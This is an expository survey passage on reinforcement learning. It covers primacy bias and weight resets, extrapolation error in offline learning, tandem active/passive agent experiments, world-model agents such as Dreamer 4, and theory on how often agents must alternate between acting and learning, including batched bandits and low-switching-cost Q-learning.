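Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a simulated four-legged running task, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They use the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experience and then fail to learn from what comes later. Their experiment was an extreme case,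 with 1,000 updates per stored transition compared with 7.5 in SPEQ's first long phase.

The agent might have failed because its bad policy collected bad data. To test this, a SAC agent was trained with 9 updates per step, and it also performed poorly on this task. Its whole buffer was then given to a newly initialised copy, whose returns rose quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had therefore been good enough, and the problem was in the network that had trained on them from the start.

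This suggested resetting some or all of the network's weights to random values from time to time while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tried this with SAC, with SPR on 26 Atari games, and with DrQ on simulated control from images. The scores below are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, and the Atari scores are on a different scale from the others.

| Algorithm | What the reset covers | Interval in steps | Without resets | With resets |
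|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Each figure comes from the best setting found for that method, so the agents with resets could use higher update-to-data ratios. Resets made no lasting difference on a simple running task that the agent had already mastered.

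Performance drops after each reset but can recover within a few thousand steps, because the replay buffer still holds the agent's past experience. Emptying the buffer as well severely hurt performance. Even a temporary drop is inconvenient for a working robot. An agent with separate learning phases could reset at the start of a pause and retrain before acting again, but Nikishin and colleagues resumed normal training immediately after each reset and did not test this.

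The original NFQ went much further and trained a new network in every round. When Lange and colleagues went back to starting with a new network after each episode, learning became much slower. The best policy appeared only after 413 episodes, and later in the run about half the policies failed to keep the pole up reliably. Part of the slowdown may have come from running only one round per episode instead of four, which they did because training from scratch took so long.

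Overestimated values are another possible explanation for the failures, besides overfitting to early data. Hussing (2024) examined early training at high ratios in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* and found value estimates that had grown far too large, even for situations that the data covered. Hussing traces this growth to overestimated values for actions the agent had not tried, which the optimiser's momentum then amplifies. The value of 1.5 for an untried upward move in the five cells is the same kind of overestimate. Limiting the size of the network's internal features allowed agents to learn at high ratios without resets, including on difficult tasks with a simulated dog.

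The two explanations lead to different designs. If early data are the problem, an agent should gather more experience before a long phase, or occasionally reset its weights. If runaway estimates are the problem, a network that keeps them bounded should tolerate longer phases on the same data. Tests of regularisation (methods that restrain a network to prevent overfitting) have given mixed results. SPEQ depends on dropout, but Nikishin and colleagues found cases where resets overcame the bias and dropout did not. Both causes may contribute, and Hussing disputes the earlier explanation only in part.

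Something similar happened with NFQ2.0 on a real machine. In all five runs, the policies deteriorated after about 200 episodes, and neither more data nor more rounds restored them within 500 episodes. Reducing the step size seemed to delay the decline. Lange and colleagues compare the decline to overfitting but do not identify its cause.

### Who decides when to pause

SPEQ pauses every 10,000 steps because Romeo and colleagues found that this interval worked best. Halving it doubled the computation and left performance unchanged. Intervals of 50,000 and 100,000 steps lowered performance, but they also cut the number of updates made during pauses to a fifth and a tenth, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from rarer pauses and how much from fewer updates. A fixed interval will sometimes interrupt an agent that has just begun to see something new, and it uses as much computation on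 uninformative experience as on informative experience.

An agent could instead learn how to use its pauses. *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, NeurIPS 2025) describes a system based on how brains replay and reorganise memories during rest. The system alternates between a wake phase, which supplies new memories and a test score, and a sleep phase, in which a controller picks a sequence of operations. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the controller to pick operations that raise the next wake phase's score. In two of the paper's three kinds of task, the controller chooses between training the underlying agent on stored memories, using those memories to update a model that generates new examples, and training the agent on generated examples.

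In one task, the system sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes. When all ten classes appeared in every wake phase, the controller learned to train on stored pictures. When only two appeared at a time, it learned to build the generative model and train on its output. That output included examples of classes from earlier phases, which reduced catastrophic forgetting.

| Approach | Accuracy, all classes each time | Accuracy, two classes at a time |
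|---|---|---|
| Learned control | 41.1% | 30.7% |
| Stored pictures only | 41.1% | 17.1% |
| Generated pictures only | 35.5% | 30.7% |

In each setting, the controller only matched the better fixed rule. It is useful when nobody knows in advance which setting applies, but it needs many sleep and wake phases to learn which rule to use.

A second task used a small maze in which one barrier appeared and another disappeared between phases. The controller learned to update its model of the maze and then practise on simulated journeys. It reached the goal 82% of the time, compared with 16% after training on the 50 stored journeys alone. Spens and colleagues did not report a comparison with a fixed schedule of simulated practice, so most of the gain may come from the simulation rather than the control.

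The controller does not decide when a sleep phase starts or ends in any of these experiments. In a third kind of task, where the system infers missing relations in family trees and maps, each phase lasts ten operations unless a random cut-off ends it sooner. Every operation except doing nothing carries a small penalty. The controller chose to do nothing more and more often as the phase went on, having learned roughly when further processing was no longer worth the penalty.

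*Model-Free Generative Replay for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Daniels, Raghavan and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent in alternating wake and sleep phases. The agent faces a series of small tasks in the video game StarCraft II and does not know when the task changes. While it is awake, a wake policy learns the current task. During sleep, a second policy learns to imitate the wake policy's recent choices. To keep its older skills, it also learns to imitate its own earlier choices in situations produced by a generative model. This model generates the network's internal features, which are simpler than full game observations. When the agent wakes, the sleep policy suggests some of its actions, and these suggestions fade out as the wake policy improves.

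The agent trained on each task for 2 million steps, about 6% of the steps used to train an expert agent on that task alone, and in most scenarios it reached 80 to 90% of the expert's performance. The 6% figure probably exaggerates the agent's efficiency, since an agent trained until it stops improving may spend much of its time on the last small gains. In a fairer comparison, with an ordinary agent that learned the same tasks in sequence without sleep, the sleeping agent did better on almost all measures.

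Daniels and colleagues found that using recent experience and a small store of randomly chosen real observations, 96 from each sleep phase, gave a significant improvement over the ordinary agent. Adding generated features improved the results slightly more. Without the real observations, the features the network computed drifted away from those the model generated, and the agent forgot more.

This agent also sleeps on a set schedule. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could sleep when it detects that the task has changed. Romeo and colleagues propose using the errors in the value estimates, or how fast the policy improves, to decide when to pause and for how long. Both groups leave these proposals to future work, so a person still sets the interval in all three systems.

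## Learning from fixed data with no acting at all

SPEQ and NFQ2.0 resumed acting after each learning phase, so new experience could reveal their errors. With a fixed dataset, an overrated action, such as the upward move in the five cells, stays overrated until training ends. The risk is greatest for actions that rarely appear in the data.

### How a small error changes the choice

Suppose a state offers two actions: left, which is worth 1.0, and right, which is worth 0.8. The policy that collected the data went left 99% of the time. A network trained on these data estimates left at 0.99 and right at 1.05. Its average squared error over the data is only about 0.0007, because nearly all the data concern left. But a new policy that picks the action with the higher estimate goes right every time and earns 0.8, while the old policy earned 0.998 on average. If the network had underestimated right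 by the same amount, at 0.55, the new policy would have gone left and earned 1.0.

More actions make such an error more likely. Suppose a game has 18 actions, 17 of them rare, and each rare action independently has a 10% chance of being estimated above the best action. The chance that at least one rare action is estimated above the best one is then 83%.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for error in a learning target caused by estimates for states and actions missing from the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on data from a single policy. Even those designed for fixed data did not outperform the policy that produced the data.

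### Two agents with the same experience

A fixed dataset may be worse than the data an online agent gathers, so an offline agent's failure does not prove that acting matters. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this difference by training two Double DQN agents in tandem. The active agent played Atari games and learned as usual. The passive agent never chose a move during training, but it received the same batches of transitions in the same order and applied the same learning rule. Only the random starting weights of the two networks differed. The design follows a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two coupled young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one controlling their movements developed adequate vision.

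Each run lasted 200 million steps, and both agents were tested separately after every million. The passive agent generally failed to learn well, even though the active agent learned well from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average across 57 games. Their estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took, but less so for the rest. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overrated some actions, and these errors grew as training went on.

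In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally and then copied it, weights included. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started out playing well, and its data came from the same policy it started with, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. They also trained a copy on the agent's frozen replay buffer. This copy declined more slowly but ended up at about the same level. The frozen buffer held fewer transitions, but they came from many successive policies and so probably covered more of the alternative actions.

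The passive agent did worse when it was trained more, with several updates for each update of the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues also let both agents play and trained the passive agent on a mixture of their data. With 10 to 20% of its own data, the performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and with 50% it disappeared.

### Bootstrapping, coverage and the network

Ostrovski and colleagues varied three possible causes of the gap separately: bootstrapping from bad estimates, poor coverage of alternative actions in the data, and a neural network's tendency to extrapolate wrongly.

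To test the role of bootstrapping, the researchers gave the passive agent the learning targets that the active agent had computed. The passive agent stopped overestimating, but most of the performance gap between the two agents remained. The researchers then removed bootstrapping and trained a copy of a good agent, by ordinary regression, to predict the returns that the frozen original obtained. The copy's prediction error on the data fell, but performance collapsed when it chose the actions with the highest estimates. A network trained the same way from fresh weights never did better than random play. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but does not cause it. The choice in the two-action state also flips without bootstrapping.

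Coverage mattered much more. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's score when the active agent made more random moves. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous move instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. This kind of randomness does not add new choices to the data. A larger buffer for the passive agent mostly delayed its decline. Worst-case theorems suggest that broad coverage of states may not be enough even for a linear value function.

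The network's flexibility also mattered. On simple control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. On Atari, the passive agent matched the active one when it shared all of the active network's layers except the last and trained only its own last layer. In another test, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent did not take. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, so the passive network could represent a good policy.

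Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the combination of a flexible network and fixed data with poor coverage. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless the method has strong regularisation or other built-in restrictions. Their passive agents had neither, so the experiments do not show how well algorithms designed for fixed data can perform.

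### Three remedies

The first remedy is to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The 2018 paper did this by restricting the agent's actions to ones like those in the batch. A softer version rewards high estimated value and subtracts a penalty for departing from the data:

J(π) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π_data)

The sum runs over actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximises this quantity in the two-action state goes right only 1.8% of the time, despite the wrong estimate. However, a policy kept close to mediocre data has little room to improve.

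The second remedy makes the value estimates pessimistic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), usually shortened to CQL, adds a term to the ordinary loss:

loss = α [ E_μ Q(s, a) − E_data Q(s, a) ] + ½ E_data (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here E means an average, and μ is a distribution over actions the agent might take. Training lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and raises the values of actions in the data. Both adjustments apply to an action that is common in the data, so its value hardly changes, while the value of a rare action mostly falls. If μ gives left and right equal weight and α = 0.002, the estimate for right drops from 1.05 to 0.952 and the estimate for left rises slightly to 0.991, so the agent goes left. When μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value.

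CQL would also reject the action right if it really were worth 1.05, because the penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on whether its estimate is correct. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL performed worse on two simulated locomotion tasks as the share of random behaviour mixed with expert data rose.

The third remedy is to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, look one step ahead for each action. They add the model's predicted reward to the discounted value of the state it predicts, which gives q(s, a). The policy then trains towards

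p(a|s) = π(a|s) exp( q(s, a) − v(s) ) / Z(s)

where v(s) is the estimated value of the current state and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy shifts towards actions that the model predicts will turn out better than the state's usual value. Their algorithm, ROSMO, also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions when the model rates them above that value.

A model can also be wrong about unfamiliar situations. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how prediction errors compound over several steps outside the data, and how a policy may find high rewards that exist only because of those errors.

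### Why MuZero Unplugged did so well

The results of MuZero Unplugged, the version of MuZero that trains only by reanalysing stored play, seem to contradict the tandem result. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on recordings of a DQN agent in 46 Atari games. It matched or beat that agent in 44 games and was slightly worse in the other two. In several games, its score was more than 20 times higher. It had no pessimism term and no penalty for departing from the data.

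One difference is in the datasets. MuZero Unplugged had 200 million frames for each game, whereas the passive agents normally drew from a buffer of the latest million transitions. But size is only part of the explanation. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero Unplugged on 1% of the data, or 2 million frames. On Asterix it scored 27,221, compared with 592 for CQL. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it scored −16 and CQL scored 19. With 10% of the data, its Pong score rose to 16.

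The training targets also differ, because a recorded transition shows the result of one action, while a tree search compares many actions from the same position. The resulting policy target also covers the actions not taken, much like the tandem test in which the passive network learned the value of every action. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the contributions of the search and the model separately. The table gives median normalised scores, in per cent, for three ways of training a network and three ways of choosing its moves.

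| How the agent chooses a move | Imitation, no model | Imitation, five-step model | Search targets, five-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 60.6 | 54.0 | 203.2 |
| Highest estimated value | 92.2 | 159.2 | 239.9 |
| Tree search | – | 169.7 | 265.3 |

Training on search targets raised the policy network's score from 54.0% to 203.2%, even though the agent did not search during play. Training the model to predict five steps ahead raised the score for choosing actions by value from 92.2% to 159.2%, although this method looks only one step ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the extra prediction task regularises the network, which would fit the tandem finding that an unrestricted network is part of the problem.

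MuZero Unplugged does less well with little data. On a simulated cart-and-pole task with 40 recorded episodes, it scored 343, below the 386 of a policy that imitated the recordings. Its best score during training was 594, so it had learned a much better policy before overfitting made it worse.

Liu and colleagues tested their own version of the program for other weaknesses. It scored 0.40 in a simple catching game where a random action replaced the agent's choice half the time, while ROSMO scored 0.92. Very deep searches also hurt its performance on their small test tasks, and limiting the depth recovered much of the loss, as would be expected if the model's errors were compounding.

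Liu and colleagues compared ROSMO with other methods on 12 Atari games, where 100% is the score of the agent that collected the data. ROSMO reached 194%, their version of MuZero Unplugged 151%, and CQL 83.5%. ROSMO took about 1 hour to reach 150%, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. To save computation, they used a smaller MuZero than the original, so these scores don't measure how well the full-size program would do. They do show that an agent can do well on fixed data without a deep search if it has a learned model and is kept close to the data.

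### Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4 applies a similar combination to a much longer task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set it the challenge of obtaining diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes for this, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of human play in three phases:

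1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to predict rewards and to imitate the players, with extra weight on sequences in which they completed one of 20 tasks.
3. The agent then practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and reinforced the actions that the model predicted would work out better than expected.

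Two choices in this design limit the damage from wrong predictions. The third phase adds a KL penalty (β = 0.3) when the policy departs from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. In the second phase, the policy is trained on the successful sequences, but the video predictions are trained only on sequences drawn evenly from the whole dataset, because a model that saw too many successes would predict them too often.

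Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. The best competing agent, which started from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and learned by imitation, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model improved on imitation most at the hardest steps. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to get diamonds from recordings alone, though it was far from reliable.

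DreamerV3, a related agent that learns online, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found them within 100 million steps of play. Those discoveries happened during training, while Dreamer 4's 0.7% is a success rate in tests, so comparing the two results does not show how much acting helps an agent learn.

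### A matched comparison in 31 environments

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of DreamerV3 agent on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects and simple games. The active agent gathered its own data for a million steps. The tandem agent received the active agent's batches in their original order, as in the Atari experiments. The passive agent could sample the active agent's complete dataset from the start. All three made the same number of updates.

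The active agents generally did best. Some passive agents learned faster at first because they had successful examples from the start, but their performance varied more and sometimes fell later. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The passive and tandem agents had learned to go where they had little data. The median number of visits in the data to each place on an agent's final route was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent.

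Like value functions, world models are vulnerable when learned from another agent's data, even though the physics of a task are the same for every policy. Chen and colleagues gave tandem agents an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. The gap between the tandem and active agents almost disappeared on one hopping task but remained large on a four-legged running task, so errors in the model were only part of the problem. Even a good model is trained on good data mainly around its own agent's behaviour, and a different policy can leave that region.

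Agents that learned only from the second half of the active agent's data, collected when it was already skilled, performed worse than those that also saw its early attempts. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake covered more situations and helped offline agents on many tasks, but contained too little relevant behaviour for harder ones. Collecting data with a mixture of task and exploration rewards worked better on those harder tasks.

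These results are compatible with Dreamer 4's success. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary DreamerV3 agent with nothing to keep it close to the data, while Dreamer 4 began by imitating people and was penalized for departing from their behavior. Nobody has run Dreamer 4 in tandem with an active copy, so the size of its remaining disadvantage is unknown.

### Repairing an offline policy

Chen and colleagues next let passive agents act a little during training. When an agent's own experience amounted to 10% of the dataset, it generally matched the active agent's performance. They also tried collecting data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they divided the world model's error on the agent's current behaviour by its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% self-collected data, not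 counting the test episodes needed to calculate the ratio.

Interaction often starts only after offline training has finished, and the first updates can then make the agent worse, because it visits new situations where its old value estimates may be wrong. *FORCE* (2026) calls the resulting drop in performance a "cold-start" collapse and adds a warm-up stage to prevent it. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) warns that simply continuing to train a simulation-trained policy on a real robot can cause catastrophic forgetting. In *SmoothRL* (2026), the success rate of a robot learning to open a box fell below that of its starting policy, to 20%, after 150 practice episodes, before reaching 90%. On a pen-capping task, the same method had no such setback, and success rose from 8% to 67% in the first phase of practice.

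*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of starting policy as part of the problem, because some offline policies improve with online training while others get worse. Its method divides a limited number of episodes among several candidate policies. After each episode, it updates the policy that acted, forecasts how that policy's performance will change, and uses the forecasts to choose which candidate acts next.

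A robot can also gather its own data and then learn from them in an offline phase. In *Q-VGM* (2026), a two-armed robot began with 10 demonstrations for each of three tasks. It then recorded 100 attempts per task and trained on these without further acting. Successes in 20 trials rose from 12 to 19 for handing over a microphone, from 15 to 20 for picking up a cup, and from 13 to 20 for lifting a pot. The data were fixed during training but came from the robot's own policy, so they included its mistakes. In the tandem experiments, an agent's own fixed data were not enough to prevent collapse. Q-VGM used only 500 policy updates and an algorithm designed for offline learning, which may explain the different outcome.

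*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that needed little practice to improve on what it had learned from recorded data. The two-armed robot had learned to pack groceries from data that included exploratory behaviour, and it completed the whole task in 12 of 20 trials. It then practised on the real task and made 200 updates, ten after each of 20 successful attempts. Each batch contained equal amounts of old demonstrations and new successes, the same mix that closed the gap in the tandem experiments. Afterwards it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the average share of the task completed also rose, from 74.4% to 98.3%.

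A second policy, trained on standard demonstrations, started at 20% success and did not improve with online practice. It seemed to rely on irrelevant features of the scene, and it packed a bag of chips when told to pack a different item.

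## How often acting and learning must alternate

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, passive agents generally caught up with active ones once 10% of their data was their own. An agent may therefore not need to act after every update, but it seems to need to act again at some point. Theorists have worked out how many switches between acting and learning are enough for some simple problems and have partial answers for harder ones.

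### Exploring once, then committing

The simplest such problem is the two-armed bandit. It has one state and two actions, called arms, and each arm pays a random reward whose average is fixed but unknown. A company choosing between two website layouts faces this problem with every visitor. Researchers score an agent by its regret, the reward it can expect to lose over T steps by not always choosing the better arm:

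R(T) = Δ · E[N(T)]

Here Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards, N(T) is the number of times the agent pulls the worse arm, and E means the expected value.

In an A/B test, a company tries both arms equally often and then settles on the one that did better. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) proved in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that this strategy is suboptimal, however well the agent times the switch. For large T, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee grows as C log T / Δ, where log is the natural logarithm and C depends on what the agent is allowed to do and whether it knows the gap Δ.

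| Strategy | C, gap unknown | C, gap known |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely at every step | 2 | 1/2 |
| Explore until confident, then commit | 4 | 1 |
| Explore for a fixed time, then commit | No workable setting | 4 |

Over a million steps with an unknown gap of 0.2, these formulas give a loss of about 138 for an agent that chooses freely and 276 for one that must commit.

The difference comes from how well each agent knows the better arm. An agent that chooses freely soon spends most of its time on that arm and learns its average almost exactly, so it can rank the arms wrongly only if its estimate for the worse arm is too high by the whole gap Δ. An agent that samples both arms equally can also rank them wrongly if its estimate for the worse arm is Δ/2 too high and its estimate for the better arm is Δ/2 too low. Two small errors are more likely to occur together than one error twice their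 size, so ruling them out takes twice as many pulls of the worse arm, 4 log T / Δ² instead of 2 log T / Δ².

The proof applies to long runs and assumes normally distributed rewards and equal sampling while the agent explores. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, explore-then-commit did very well at first and fell behind only after well over 250 steps (TΔ² much larger than 10). The relative loss can also shrink when there are more arms. If all the inferior arms are equally good, Garivier and colleagues bound it at 1/√(K − 1) for K arms, which is 100% for two arms and 10% for 101.

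Exploring a second time removes the penalty and restores the constants of 2 and 1/2. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the agent explores both arms, commits to the leader for a long stretch, and then returns to the neglected arm until the data show which arm is better. By then the agent has a precise estimate of the leader's average, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the other arm. With two arms, a version that receives its results only at the end of each round needs a number of rounds that does not grow with T.

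### A handful of growing batches

In explore-then-commit, the agent sees each reward immediately and can use it to decide when to stop exploring. Doctors running a clinical trial usually cannot do this, because they treat patients in groups and wait months for the outcomes. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) divided the T pulls into M batches and let the choices in each batch depend only on results from earlier ones. They looked for the lowest worst-case regret, meaning the regret at whichever gap makes it largest.

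With no limit on batches, the best worst-case regret grows as √T. With M batches, it grows as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from logarithmic factors, and no strategy with M batches can achieve a lower power of T. The last column below applies the formula to a million steps.

| Batches | Power of T | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,683 |
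| 4 | 8/15 | 1,585 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The values omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how quickly the penalty shrinks but do not predict actual losses. For five batches, the logarithmic factor in the guarantee would multiply the value by about 1.8.

The strategy that achieves these rates pulls both arms equally often in every batch but the last. After each of these batches, it tests for a clear winner and commits to that arm if it finds one. If it never does, it uses the arm with the higher average reward in the last batch. The batches grow rapidly. With three batches and a million steps, the first ends at about step 2,700 and the second at about step 139,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

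This growth explains why so few batches are enough. If the agent cannot tell two arms apart after t steps, their average rewards probably differ by no more than about 1/√t. The agent can then explore for another √T · √t steps while adding only about √T to its regret. The batches therefore end near T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on, with each one halving the distance between the exponent and 1. Up to constants, the number of batches needed grows as log log T, which in base 2 is about 4.3 for a million steps and 4.9 for a billion.

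Equal batches do much worse. If five equal batches cover a million steps and the gap is 0.1, the agent pulls the worse arm 100,000 times in the first batch and loses 10,000 in reward before it sees any results. SPEQ, which stops every 10,000 steps for a long learning phase, also uses equal intervals. The bandit result does not show that these intervals are wrong, because SPEQ was judged by how well the trained agent performs, whereas regret also counts the reward lost during training.

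Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of arms and proved that about log log T batches are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that letting an agent use its results so far to decide when the next batch ends can lower the worst-case regret by at most a factor of order M², apart from logarithmic factors, where M is the number of batches and is small in the cases of interest. Romeo and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues both proposed letting agents choose when to pause, but the possible gain from this is limited in a bandit whose rewards never change.

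Worst-case regret is a lenient standard for easy problems. When the gap Δ is large, an agent with unlimited batches loses only about log T / Δ, and guaranteeing this rate takes about log T batches. Gao and colleagues show that with only M batches, regret can be higher by a factor of about T^(1/M). For a million steps, this factor is 16 with five batches and 2.7 with fourteen. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) presents a method that achieves near-optimal worst-case and gap-dependent regret without needing T in advance. It uses at most about log T batches, and about log log T on average in any given problem.

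Perchet and colleagues also simulated two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1. With normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, five batches of increasing size gave lower regret than UCB2, an established algorithm that used roughly 50 batches. UCB2 usually did better outside this range. For a medical study with a six-month wait for outcomes, they estimate that their batches would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

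All these results require each arm's average reward to stay constant, and an agent that rarely switches between acting and learning can lose a lot of reward if the averages change. Suppose an agent with three batches has correctly committed to the better arm, and the two arms swap averages at step 500,000. With a gap of 0.2, the agent loses 100,000 in expected reward over the remaining half million steps, because its schedule gives it no later chance to change arms.

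### Changing the policy rarely

In a task with several states, an action also determines what the agent can learn next. An agent following a wrong policy may never reach the part of the environment that would reveal the mistake. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) studied how often an agent must change its policy in such tasks. The number of changes matters because each new policy may need its own approval in medicine, and each change may require recompiling and measuring the code in compiler optimisation.

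The analysis covers episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, all small enough for the policy to be stored in a table. The global switching cost counts how many times the policy changes, regardless of how many entries change each time. The main measure, the local switching cost, counts the individual entries that change, so changing the action for three combinations of state and time step adds 3.

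"Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost" describes a version of Q-learning that keeps two tables of value estimates. The agent updates the first table after every visit to a state and action, adding a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often. It uses the second table to choose actions. At first it refreshes the second table from the first after every visit to a given state and action, but later it does so only when the number of visits has grown by a small fraction since the last refresh. For episodes of ten steps, the paper's formulas imply about 1,000 refreshes in the first 1,000 visits to a given state and action, then only about 1,500 more by the millionth visit.

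With infrequent policy switches, the worst-case regret grows at the same rate as for the ordinary version, which can change its policy after every episode. Over K episodes, the local switching cost is at most of order H³SA log(K/A), and any agent whose regret per episode shrinks towards zero must have a switching cost of at least order HSA. Because the policy stays fixed between switches, several machines can gather experience with it without communicating. Bai and colleagues prove that this gives a speed-up nearly proportional to the number of machines, up to a certain number.

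The agent continues to learn while its policy is fixed. The theorem therefore limits how often the policy must be updated with new estimates, but it gives no evidence that the agent can stop computing those estimates for long periods without harm. It also assumes an exact table and an environment whose rules don't change.

### One switch from exploring to planning

An agent can even manage with a single switch if it explores for that purpose. In Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It then stops acting, receives a reward function, and must compute a policy from its records whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Their method works as follows:

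1. For each state and time step, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being there and uses an existing online algorithm to learn policies that reach it.
2. It draws policies at random from this collection and records the episodes they produce.
3. It estimates from these records how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. For every reward function it receives, it plans a policy using those estimates.

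The method can ignore any state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because such a state hardly affects the return.

The number of episodes grows as S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of the episode length. Learning for a single known reward needs a number that grows as SA/ε², so exploring without a reward takes S times as many episodes, or 100 times as many for a task with 100 states, ignoring constants. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this extra factor. The same data can then be used for any number of reward functions, which helps because engineers often adjust a reward many times before an agent behaves as they want. By these rates, a single long exploration starts to need fewer episodes than learning each reward separately after about S different rewards.

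This formalizes part of what Riedmiller and colleagues wanted from a separate collector. But the agent changes its behaviour many times during exploration as it learns to reach new states, so the theorem does not imply that a single fixed policy could have gathered the data.

The original result applies to environments whose states and actions can be listed in a table. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the same two phases to environments with a linear structure, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends them to a more flexible class of functions. In one version of the kernel-based method, the agent can query a simulator at any state and action, and it always chooses the pair where its prediction is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on which pairs the agent has already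 queried, not on the results, so it could list all its queries in advance.

### When one batch is not enough

In other problems, an agent that chooses all its data in advance can need exponentially more than one that learns online. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for problems in which the true Q-function is exactly a weighted sum of known features. The learner has exact knowledge of the rewards and transitions it observes, and its data come from the best distribution that anyone could choose before knowing which problem of the class it faces. Even so, some of these problems require exponentially many data points to find a good policy or to evaluate a given one.

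This result does not apply to reward-free exploration because its guarantees rest on stronger assumptions about the environment. The bound also concerns the hardest problems in a class, and many real datasets may be far easier. The tandem experiments showed a similar disadvantage with neural networks, though without a proof.

One more round of acting may not remove the difficulty. According to *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with d features may need at least on the order of log log d batches to keep the amount of data polynomial in d. It is still unknown whether that many batches would be enough. In bandits, the required number of batches grows at the same log log rate, but with the number of steps, and a strategy that achieves this rate is known.

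### Few deployments with neural networks

None of these theorems covers the deep networks that most large agents use. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) tested such networks experimentally. It counts one deployment each time a new policy goes out to collect data. After each deployment, the agent trains on the stored data without acting, and the resulting policy collects the next batch.

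Their algorithm, BREMEN, learns a model of the environment and uses it to improve the policy offline. They compared it on simulated tasks with an online model-based method, two methods designed for fixed data, and SAC. Every algorithm had the same number of deployments and collected either 100,000 or 200,000 transitions per deployment. BREMEN performed well at both batch sizes, while the other four made little progress.

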